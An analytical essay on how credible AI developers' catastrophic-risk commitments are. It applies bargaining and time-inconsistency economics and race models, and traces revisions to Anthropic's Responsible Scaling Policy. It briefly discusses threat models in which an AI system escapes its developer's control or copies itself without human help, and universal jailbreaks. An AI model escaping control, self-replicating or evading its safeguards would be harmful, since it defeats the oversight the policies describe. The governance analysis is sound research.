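# Credibility of AI Safety Commitments That Depend on One Actor Holding Firm

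## What a safety commitment is and when it can be believed

An AI safety commitment is a promise about what a company or a public body will do if an AI system turns out to be dangerous. Commitments about catastrophic risk come mostly from developers, the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable models of their time). Most are if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place, or to stop work, if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Such a promise is easy to make while no model is near that level, but keeping it can mean losing a great deal of money, position or political favour. Whether it is kept often depends entirely on a single company or regulator refusing to go ahead.

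### One promise, taken apart

Holden Karnofsky gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped develop the idea the year before, so he writes as an advocate, though a fairly candid one. In his example, a model could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The novice probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the line if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

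Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

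The promise has three parts: a capability threshold (the coaching ability), a required action (the safeguards, or a halt if they are not in place) and a judge, who decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The judge is the easiest part to overlook. Karnofsky writes that "a company or regulator" might adopt the commitment, and it matters a great deal which of them does.

Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon is hard. Nobody can run the direct test, which would be to give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they end up with a weapon. Evaluators instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, far more often, sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably a long way from the threshold. A good score is much less conclusive, since the model may have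 memorised similar material. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompting or further training would bring out. Karnofsky concedes that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

Developers have already had to make such judgments under uncertainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out a threshold crossing on further testing. In such cases, whoever makes the judgment decides whether to treat the threshold as crossed.

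### Who has made such promises

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document setting out its thresholds, safeguards and decision procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit Britain hosted that November. A year later, Karnofsky cited three relatively detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

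More companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. "In the extreme", the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

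Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025. The most important difference here is whether the twelve companies state conditions for halting deployment and development. By METR's count, six state conditions for halting both, five for halting only one, and Cohere for neither.

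The promise to publish a framework by the deadline was small and easy to keep. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework for four of the original sixteen signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies published in July 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still lacked a full one. Missing a publishing deadline is much less serious than releasing a dangerous model, but the Seoul text attaches no consequence to either.

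### What makes a promise credible

A developer makes a safety commitment when it gives up an option in a named situation. Much of what developers publish about safety consists instead of forecasts, goals and statements of intent. A forecast, such as an estimate of when models will be able to design weapons, can be wrong, but the developer cannot break it. A goal describes what the developer would like to achieve, and falling short is disappointing but does not break a promise. A statement of intent describes the developer's current plan, which the developer remains free to change. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, asks companies to explain their plans for various situations but to separate those explanations from binding commitments.

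The wording often shows how firm a commitment is. In the excerpts that METR collected, Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's document sets out procedures that the company "may utilize". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was somewhere between the two. If safeguards were late, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", and the second option gives it a good deal of discretion.

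Firm wording alone does not make a commitment believable. The standard account of why anyone should believe a commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He argued that a threat that would hurt the person making it fails unless that person can show that he "would, ex post, have an incentive to carry it out". Sincerity when making the threat does not help much, because the audience wants to know what the speaker will want later.

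His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe this, since the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, in view of the seller, that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,500 would then cost him $21,500 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes the option of breaking a promise or makes breaking it worse for the person who made it.

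Schelling also noted that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer's commitment is only as reliable as the third party's refusal to cancel. A developer that can amend its own safety policy is in a weaker position than the house buyer, because it can release itself from its commitment without anyone else's agreement.

*Demonstrating Restraint (2026)*, a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe. Safety requires a stricter definition, because an audience may trust a promise that its maker will have strong reasons to break, and trust alone will not keep a dangerous model off the market. Here, a credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when doing so requires a sacrifice, or that someone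 else can compel it to keep. The paper's two families of mechanism also apply well to safety commitments. A government or a company can send a costly signal, which shows or changes what it stands to lose, or it can foreclose the option of breaking its promise by making it difficult or impossible to go back.

Safety promises are in one respect harder to make credible than the threats Schelling analyzed. Someone whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, but a developer that promises to stop at a threshold will have to stop if its research goes well, because that research brings the threshold closer. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

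Schelling's essay warned against defining a transgression by "some critical degree or amount that will be deemed intolerable". The signatories at Seoul in 2024 promised thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Schelling objected that when a limit is a matter of degree and someone has to judge it, both parties to the threat will prefer, at the decisive moment, to find that nobody has crossed it. He was writing about adversaries, not a developer assessing its own model, but the developer has the same interest in finding that the limit hasn't been crossed, and the doubtful tests described above give it plenty of room to reach that finding honestly. Schelling proposed tying the response to visible acts and dividing it into small steps, each involving so little sacrifice that people would expect it.

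### Gatekeepers and racers

How much a refusal achieves depends on who else can do what the actor refuses to do. A sole gatekeeper is an actor whose refusal stops the act. A regulator whose licence every company needs is a sole gatekeeper within its borders. A racer is one of several actors who could all do the act, so its refusal may only change who does it first. If a developer declines to build a dangerous model and its nearest competitor is four months behind, the refusal delays the model by roughly four months, unless the competitor declines too.

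A company can have sole control over one outcome but not another. Anthropic alone decides whether to publish the weights of its own models, and if it refuses, they stay unpublished unless someone steals them. It has no such control over whether someone else trains a model with the same abilities. Disputes about whether a developer's promise is worth anything often depend on which of these acts the speakers have in mind.

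A racer's restraint can still be useful. Four months may be enough to repair vulnerable software, and a careful developer might use the time to build safeguards that others copy. But the racer has no simple answer to a colleague who asks what the sacrifice is for. Any racer, unlike a true sole gatekeeper, can argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. This marginal-risk argument gets stronger with each competitor that catches up.

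In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky proposed that early voluntary commitments could carry an escape clause, a written condition that lets the developer relax its promise if an actor outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. By Schelling's reasoning, any visible loophole weakens a commitment, and this clause is one. The argument for it is that a promise to stand still while others overtake was never very believable. AI Lab Watch suggests a conditional commitment for steps that are costly and ineffective when one developer takes them alone. Unlike a unilateral commitment, which holds whatever others do, it would require the developer to act only once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same.

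Developers have been moving away from unilateral commitments. In its July 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing their competitors' behavior. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Their support was conditional on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. None of the companies committed to acting first. We would expect this from companies in a race, whether or not they are sincere about safety.

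### Where the pressure comes from

An actor racing against others faces the most pressure from rivals. A sole gatekeeper avoids most of that pressure, but people who want what it refuses to provide can't get it elsewhere, so it may well face heavier demands from them.

The second pressure is financial, because investors expect growth and delaying a product loses revenue. The Carnegie Endowment primer says that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which they did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, one of the two safeguards that Karnofsky's example depends on.

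One part of a government may want fewer limits on a model while another wants it withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. A developer that promises to hold firm therefore has to resist pressure to remove limits without using the promise as an excuse to resist an order to withdraw a model.

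Staff are the fourth source. Employees can want a release badly, or threaten to leave over one. Schelling described union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. An executive who often tells the whole company in plain terms that it will stop at a certain point has done something similar. This works only if employees can object openly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

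Regulators face the same four pressures in different forms. They compete with other jurisdictions that would welcome the industry, their budget and tax revenue are at stake, ministers can pressure them, and their own officials may disagree about whether to act.

### Five questions to ask of any promise

Five questions identify most of the differences between a promise that can hold and one that cannot. The table applies them to the Seoul commitments.

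| Question | Answer in the Seoul text |
|---|---|
| Who sets the line? | Each signatory, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |
| Who judges that a model has reached it? | The signatory, which should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Who can rewrite the promise? | The signatory can change its approach if it gives its reasons in public |
| What does a breach cost? | The text names no penalty |
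| Who can see a breach? | The public, except where disclosure would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information; home governments should learn more |

On the first three questions, the signatory answers only to itself. That was perhaps unavoidable in 2024, when the science of evaluation was young, and the individual policies that followed have not changed it much. All twelve policies that METR counts include terms for their own revision, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Revisions can tighten a promise as well as loosen it, which is why the question is about who can make them.

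Judges inside companies also vary in their independence. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

When a promise carries no legal penalty, a maker who breaks it mainly risks its reputation. Schelling pointed out that pledging a reputation requires publicity. The audience has to know both what the maker promised and what happened. Vague wording prevents this even when nobody hides anything. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions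 or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

A company's employees are often the only people who can know whether it has kept its safety commitments. Most of the frameworks for governing frontier AI compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, include protections for whistleblowers. The Seoul commitments do not, so an employee who saw a signatory exceed its own limits could not rely on them for protection when reporting it.

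## Why the promise is hardest to keep when it falls due

The classic account of time inconsistency, *Rules Rather than Discretion* by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), uses a flood plain as one example. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood protection. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees.

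The same problem arises wherever people act today on what they expect a government to do tomorrow. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each step is still the best choice when its turn comes, given what everyone has done by then. Such a policy doesn't account for how people's expectations of tomorrow's choice affect what they do today, because by tomorrow they have already acted. The best overall plan does account for this, so the government will later want to depart from it. Patents are another of their examples. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that always did so would discourage the next inventor. Patent law avoids this by fixing the inventor's protection in advance.

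Nobody in these examples is short-sighted or dishonest. Kydland and Prescott write that the problem is "not due to myopia", and they assume that everyone agrees on what would be good for society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, considers this the surprising part. The government disappoints a society of identical households with identical tastes, which is harder to understand than people's complaints about a greedy despot.

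### What the developer has already collected

A developer that promises to stop at a capability threshold can benefit immediately. It may find it easier to hire researchers who worry about safety, and lawmakers may be more willing to leave it alone. It only has to stop later, when a model reaches the threshold. By then the researchers have joined and the lawmakers have moved on to other things. Breaking the promise may lose the developer some future goodwill, but it can't undo the benefits the developer has already received.

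A model that can do dangerous things can usually do valuable things too, so keeping the promise tends to mean giving up the developer's most valuable product just when it is ready.

An audience that reasons like the house builders on the flood plain will discount even a sincere promise. A developer that means to stop therefore has a selfish reason to want a commitment device.

Developers that foresee what they would lose by halting might word their promises to halt guardedly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on putting development on hold until controls are sufficient. No company scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. These scores are consistent with guarded wording, but they cannot show why the companies chose it.

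### A pause that costs 10

In a made-up example, a developer's model has just reached the threshold at which the developer promised to pause. If the developer pauses, it loses 10 units of value in sales and competitive position and gains 4, its own share of the benefit of avoiding an accident. Pausing leaves it 6 worse off, so it breaks the promise unless it would lose at least 6 by doing so.

The public might gain 100 from the same pause, but that makes no difference to a developer that counts only its own share. Leaders who care about the public would count more than 4, and if they counted 10 they would need no penalty to keep their word. Outsiders ask about penalties because they can't observe how much of the gain leaders count.

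Suppose also that the promise had earlier brought the developer goodwill worth 7. Making and keeping the promise is then worth 7 minus 6, or 1, so the promise was worth making even for a developer that fully intended to keep it. Making and breaking it is worth 7. The developer would gladly have signed a binding version at the start, but when the threshold arrives it would rather not have signed.

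A fine of 6 would solve this, but most safety promises carry no fine, and the developer mainly stands to lose its reputation. The standard treatment of that penalty is Barro and Gordon (1983), *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, which examines when a central bank's fear of losing its reputation can replace an enforceable rule. The paper compares the temptation (what the bank gains by cheating today) with the enforcement (what it loses later because people no longer trust it). The bank keeps its word only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

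In the pause example, the temptation is 6. Suppose a breach loses the developer 2 in every later period, because hiring is harder and officials are less accommodating. Later losses count for less than present ones, and the discount factor δ is how much a loss of 1 in the next period counts today. The total loss is then 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ). With a discount factor of 0.8, the loss is 8, which is more than the temptation, so the developer pauses. With 0.6 it is only 3, so the developer goes ahead. The loss equals the temptation when the discount factor is 0.75.

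The discount factor depends both on how patient the developer is and on the chance that there will be a next period in which its reputation still matters. Suppose a developer values next year at 95 percent of this year. If it expects to keep competing indefinitely, the loss from a breach is 38, far more than enough. If it thinks there is a one in three chance each year that the race will end, its discount factor drops to about 0.63 and the loss to about 3.5. A developer that is certain the race will be over in two periods can lose at most 4, however patient it is.

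Reputation gives a developer the weakest incentive to keep its promise when the developer thinks the race will soon be over. A developer whose models are approaching dangerous capabilities has more reason than most to think so. It may also expect that the winner will no longer need anyone's goodwill.

### How much a good name can hold

Promises are harder to keep in Barro and Gordon's main case than in the pause example, because the public punishes a breach for only one period. A central bank that breaks its promise of zero inflation gains a certain amount today and loses the same amount next period, when the public expects high inflation. The bank values next period less than today, so it always does better by cheating and cannot keep the promise.

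Reputation can still sustain a weaker promise, however. The lowest inflation rate it can sustain in their model is a fraction (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the rate the bank would choose with no promise. The fraction is one ninth when the discount factor δ is 0.8 and one quarter when it is 0.6. Similarly, a developer that couldn't be trusted to stop indefinitely might be trusted to delay a release by three months, because the temptation to break that promise would be smaller.

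The longer the punishment for breaking a promise, the stronger the reason to keep it. Barro and Gordon point out that if the bank could restore its reputation at once, nothing would enforce its promise. In the simplest version of the model, the best punishment lasts for ever. But when the public cannot tell a breach from bad luck, it will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word, and then a shorter punishment is probably better. Outsiders judging a developer by doubtful capability tests are in much the same position. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to say which length of punishment will prevail. A developer deciding whether to break a promise also has to guess how long the punishment will last. In the pause example, guessing that the public will forget after one period reduces the loss from 8 to 1.6.

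In the model, a war makes the government put less weight on the future just when it badly needs money, so the temptation to break a promise rises as enforcement weakens. In one version, the central bank deliberately keeps its promises in quiet times, when that is easy, to build credibility that it can use up in an emergency. This can be sensible for a central bank, because surprise inflation is most useful in an emergency, but it defeats the purpose of a safety commitment, which is made for emergencies. A developer's record of keeping easy promises in quiet years is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when the commitment's threshold is reached.

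### Racing to the precipice

So far we have treated what a developer loses by pausing as a given number. Much of that loss comes from rivals, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry affects the care developers take.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level alone sets the chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Losing to a rival is therefore as bad as a disaster when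 enmity is 1, while a team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Each team then picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others are doing. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the safety level is μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, unless the formula gave a value above 1 before the cap was applied.

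The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from their formulas. At that value, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as the largest possible advantage in capability would give it.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
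| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column of the table, five teams are more dangerous than two with the same enmity. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners then, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

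More surprisingly, ignorance is the safest condition in the table, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This result depends on the teams having only one decision to make, with no chance to watch each other and respond or to make agreements, so it is a weaker argument against letting outsiders inspect developers' progress than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

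Information has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When each firm's newest models stay hidden until release, holding back is harder to sustain in a middle range of risk, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Greater impatience also favours racing, as in the pause example. The second model seems closer to today's industry, in which developers watch each other constantly and can revise their plans.

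### Promises with penalties between rivals

Neither of these race models includes a promise with a penalty for breaking it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added one in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize, and each developer takes precautions either in every round or in none. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but a developer who skips them risks losing everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies have been most successful.

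When skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, self-interest alone leads developers to take precautions if the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent. If the risk is below about 33 percent, they do better as a group by skipping precautions. Between those levels, they would all be better off taking precautions, but they end up skipping them.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement holds only if both sign. A developer that signs and then cheats can be slowed down as punishment, but one that declines to sign goes unpunished. Even so, in much of the middle range, the best strategy is to be safe with a partner that has signed, punish a partner that cheats, and race against anyone that refuses to sign. Refusing therefore doesn't give a developer a careful opponent to exploit.

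The penalty still has to slow down whoever imposes it only a little. When punishing reduced the punisher's speed by 0.3 units and the cheat's by 1, the arrangement worked well. When it reduced both speeds by 1, some developers kept signing and cheating. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty, and the honest developer then lost no speed by punishing.

Han and colleagues present this as a way to avoid over-regulation, since punishing every risky developer, whether or not it had promised anything, suppressed risk-taking even when it benefited the group. That conclusion applies poorly to catastrophic risk, because in the model a risk-taking developer loses only its own winnings in a disaster and nobody outside the race is harmed. This is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. The model also assumes that cheating is detected. The part about penalties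 is more useful here, because it suggests that signatories who can't punish a breach without losing much themselves should expect some breaches.

### Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

A developer that wants to go ahead at the threshold can argue that if it stops, someone less careful will get there first, so keeping the promise would make the world more dangerous. This is a better argument than pointing to its own losses. Anthropic's later policy includes a version of it. *Silent Revision* (2026) quotes the policy as promising delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The argument has some merit, but it relies on an assumption about how the risks from different systems combine.

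Suppose to begin with that only the first system built matters, perhaps because whoever builds it can prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. The careful developer's system carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries 4 percent. If the careful developer is ahead and carries on, the risk is 2 percent. If it pauses, it loses the lead with probability p and otherwise, let us say, uses the time to make its system completely safe. The risk is then 4 percent times p, which is more than 2 percent only when p is above one half. On these figures, a developer can claim that pausing makes things worse only if it thinks it would probably lose the lead by pausing.

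The break-even chance of losing the lead depends heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all of the developer's own risk. If the pause only cuts that risk to 1 percent, the break-even chance falls to one third. If the pause doesn't cut it at all, any chance of losing the lead makes pausing the riskier choice. A more reckless rival also strengthens the case for carrying on. If the rival's risk is 20 percent, even a pause that makes the developer's own system completely safe raises the total risk once the chance of losing the lead passes one tenth.

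Now suppose the risks add, because each system can cause a catastrophe regardless of which came first and the rival will build its system anyway. If the developer carries on, the total risk is about 6 percent. Pausing removes some or all of the developer's 2 percent and leaves the rival's 4. This always lowers the total, whoever leads, but by at most a third.

Both calculations hold the rival's 4 percent fixed. If the rival sees an opening and rushes, pausing could raise the risk even when the risks add. The rival might instead relax. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners only because they are racing, so if one of two teams withdrew for good, the other would have no reason to take any risk.

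The economist Gan (2026) simulated both ways of combining risk in much more detail in *Agreements Have a Clock*. His numbers are illustrative, and the very high risks come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and both are approaching AI that surpasses the best human experts. In his main case, once either reaches that level, neither adds any more danger, which is close to assuming that only the first system matters. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and puts the time into safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause for twelve months.

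On those figures, stopping alone gets nearly all the benefit of stopping together, provided that the leader starts again within twelve months. That is twice the original lead, because the follower has been making most of its progress by copying the leader and has less and less to copy once the leader stops. If u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own research, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the lead. This equals the lead if there is no copying, and twice the lead if copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Gan inferred that share from assumptions about how long catching up would take, so it isn't a measurement.

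Some of Gan's simulations support the other side. A leader that slowed down under a monthly risk ceiling, or by using older models for its research, reduced the risk from its own systems but raised the global risk from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent respectively. Both rules slowed the leader late, when its systems were most capable, and let the follower catch up at that point. When Gan assumed that each country's program stays dangerous until it finishes, even a two-year joint pause helped little, leaving the risk at 79 percent, compared with 7 percent in his main case.

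### What would settle it

The kind of danger partly indicates which case applies. If the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, each additional system is another chance of escape, and the risks roughly add. The first system matters most when the danger is that one developer gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Misuse can fit either case. Two models that help a novice make a weapon are worse than one if they reach different people or have different gaps in their safeguards, but a second model adds little risk if the first is already freely available to everyone.

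Being first doesn't in itself stop later systems from being dangerous, so a developer who claims that only the first system counts would have to show how it would prevent that. It would help to know whether past leaders could limit what their followers built, or whether followers reached the same capabilities some months later.

The chance of losing the lead is easier to study. Outsiders can measure how long rivals take to match each new model, and whether they slow down when the leader delays a release, as would be expected if they depend on copying it. Comparing the developers' safeguards would show whether the rival really is twice as dangerous, which is hard for a developer to judge about a competitor.

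The hardest thing to estimate is what the pause would achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as removing the danger of training stronger models but not the danger of using the current one, so the extra time helps only if safety research produces better protection. In Gan's scenario, bringing the final system under a ceiling of about 1 percent risk a month would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The developer has 30 months to finish, including 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were a little over half as productive as Gan assumes, that work alone would take all 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

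A developer that says stopping alone would be dangerous is making a claim about all these quantities. The developer also profits if people accept the claim, and it holds much of the evidence. The claim may still be true, but these are good reasons to ask for the figures before the threshold is reached.

### A pause as a warning

A pause can also change what rivals do. When a developer gives up a great deal of money because of what it found in its own model, that is stronger evidence than a press release, since a developer that had found nothing would have little reason to give up the money. Rivals may then test their own models more carefully, and governments may start asking them questions.

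Even a modest effect can reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose that only the first system matters and that pausing brings a 60 percent chance of losing the lead. The risk after a pause is then 2.4 percent, higher than the 2 percent from carrying on. If the warning makes the rival careful enough to cut its own risk from 4 percent to 3 percent, the risk after a pause falls to 1.8 percent and pausing is worthwhile.

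For this to work, others have to see the pause and understand the reason. If a developer quietly delays a model, others may think it is short of chips or unhappy with the product. The reason is much harder to misread if the developer publishes its test results or shows them to its rivals and its government. Even then, a rival may conclude that powerful AI is closer than it thought.

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing after that, the leader earns 0.3396 (measured against its initial profits), slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If the rival slows down too, their formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's earnings by about 1.5 percent if it fails and raises them by about 7 percent if it works, so it is worth trying if the leader thinks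 the rival has more than roughly a one in six chance of following. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down temporarily even against a rival that never will. Neither firm can be persuaded to hold back permanently if the risk is low enough.

These firms care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to others. The example also uses just one convenient set of numbers, and a real leader wouldn't know the risk of disaster or the chance that its rival will follow.

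## Policies their authors can rewrite

A developer deciding whether to race or slow down usually has a written policy to consult, which it wrote itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest such policy. Anthropic posts all nine versions online with the changes marked, so anyone can trace what happened to the promise to stop. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November.

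### One exception, then a wider one

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with a set of safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outpaced its ability to put those safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment similarly. As written, missing safeguards were enough to stop work, so nobody at the company had to decide whether stopping was worthwhile.

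The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it. A careless commercial rival would probably not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, and would make its case as publicly as it could.

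By 2025 the escape clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would be adding only a little to an existing danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 clause gave Anthropic freedom to help avert a catastrophe, but the later one rests on marginal risk, an argument a developer can make whenever a laxer competitor catches up, whether or not going ahead would help prevent one.

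Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### The test of May 2025

Anthropic made many smaller changes in these years, some stricter and some looser. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold, which is a heavier burden than passing a set list of tests. But it also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. And it turned a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a checkpoint. A model that reaches the checkpoint needs more tests, rather than the stronger safeguards that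 the old threshold would have required.

Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while it was still working out what the threat was, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for stronger safeguards. That may well be right, but a developer approaching a threshold has an interest in concluding that it set the threshold too low.

The first serious test came in May 2025. The ASL-3 safeguards covered models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic narrowed the safeguards' security requirements, which no longer included protecting a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. On 22 May it activated the safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did.

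Narrowing a requirement eight days before meeting it looks bad. Anthropic said the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its restrictions, was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also said few employees were in a position to steal a model. This reasoning is specific enough for outsiders to dispute. Anthropic also introduced the safeguards that mattered most by this reasoning, including classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related material and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks.

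Anthropic did a good deal of work before a release because of a policy it could have rewritten at any time. This is the best evidence in the policy's favour, although Anthropic was able to build the safeguards in time and the policy never had to bring about a halt.

### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026, the same week as the company's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. It was a complete rewrite that dropped the promise to stop whenever safeguards were missing, whatever competitors did.

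Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has two columns for each threshold. The first lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The industry column calls for security meant to withstand well-funded attackers, roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

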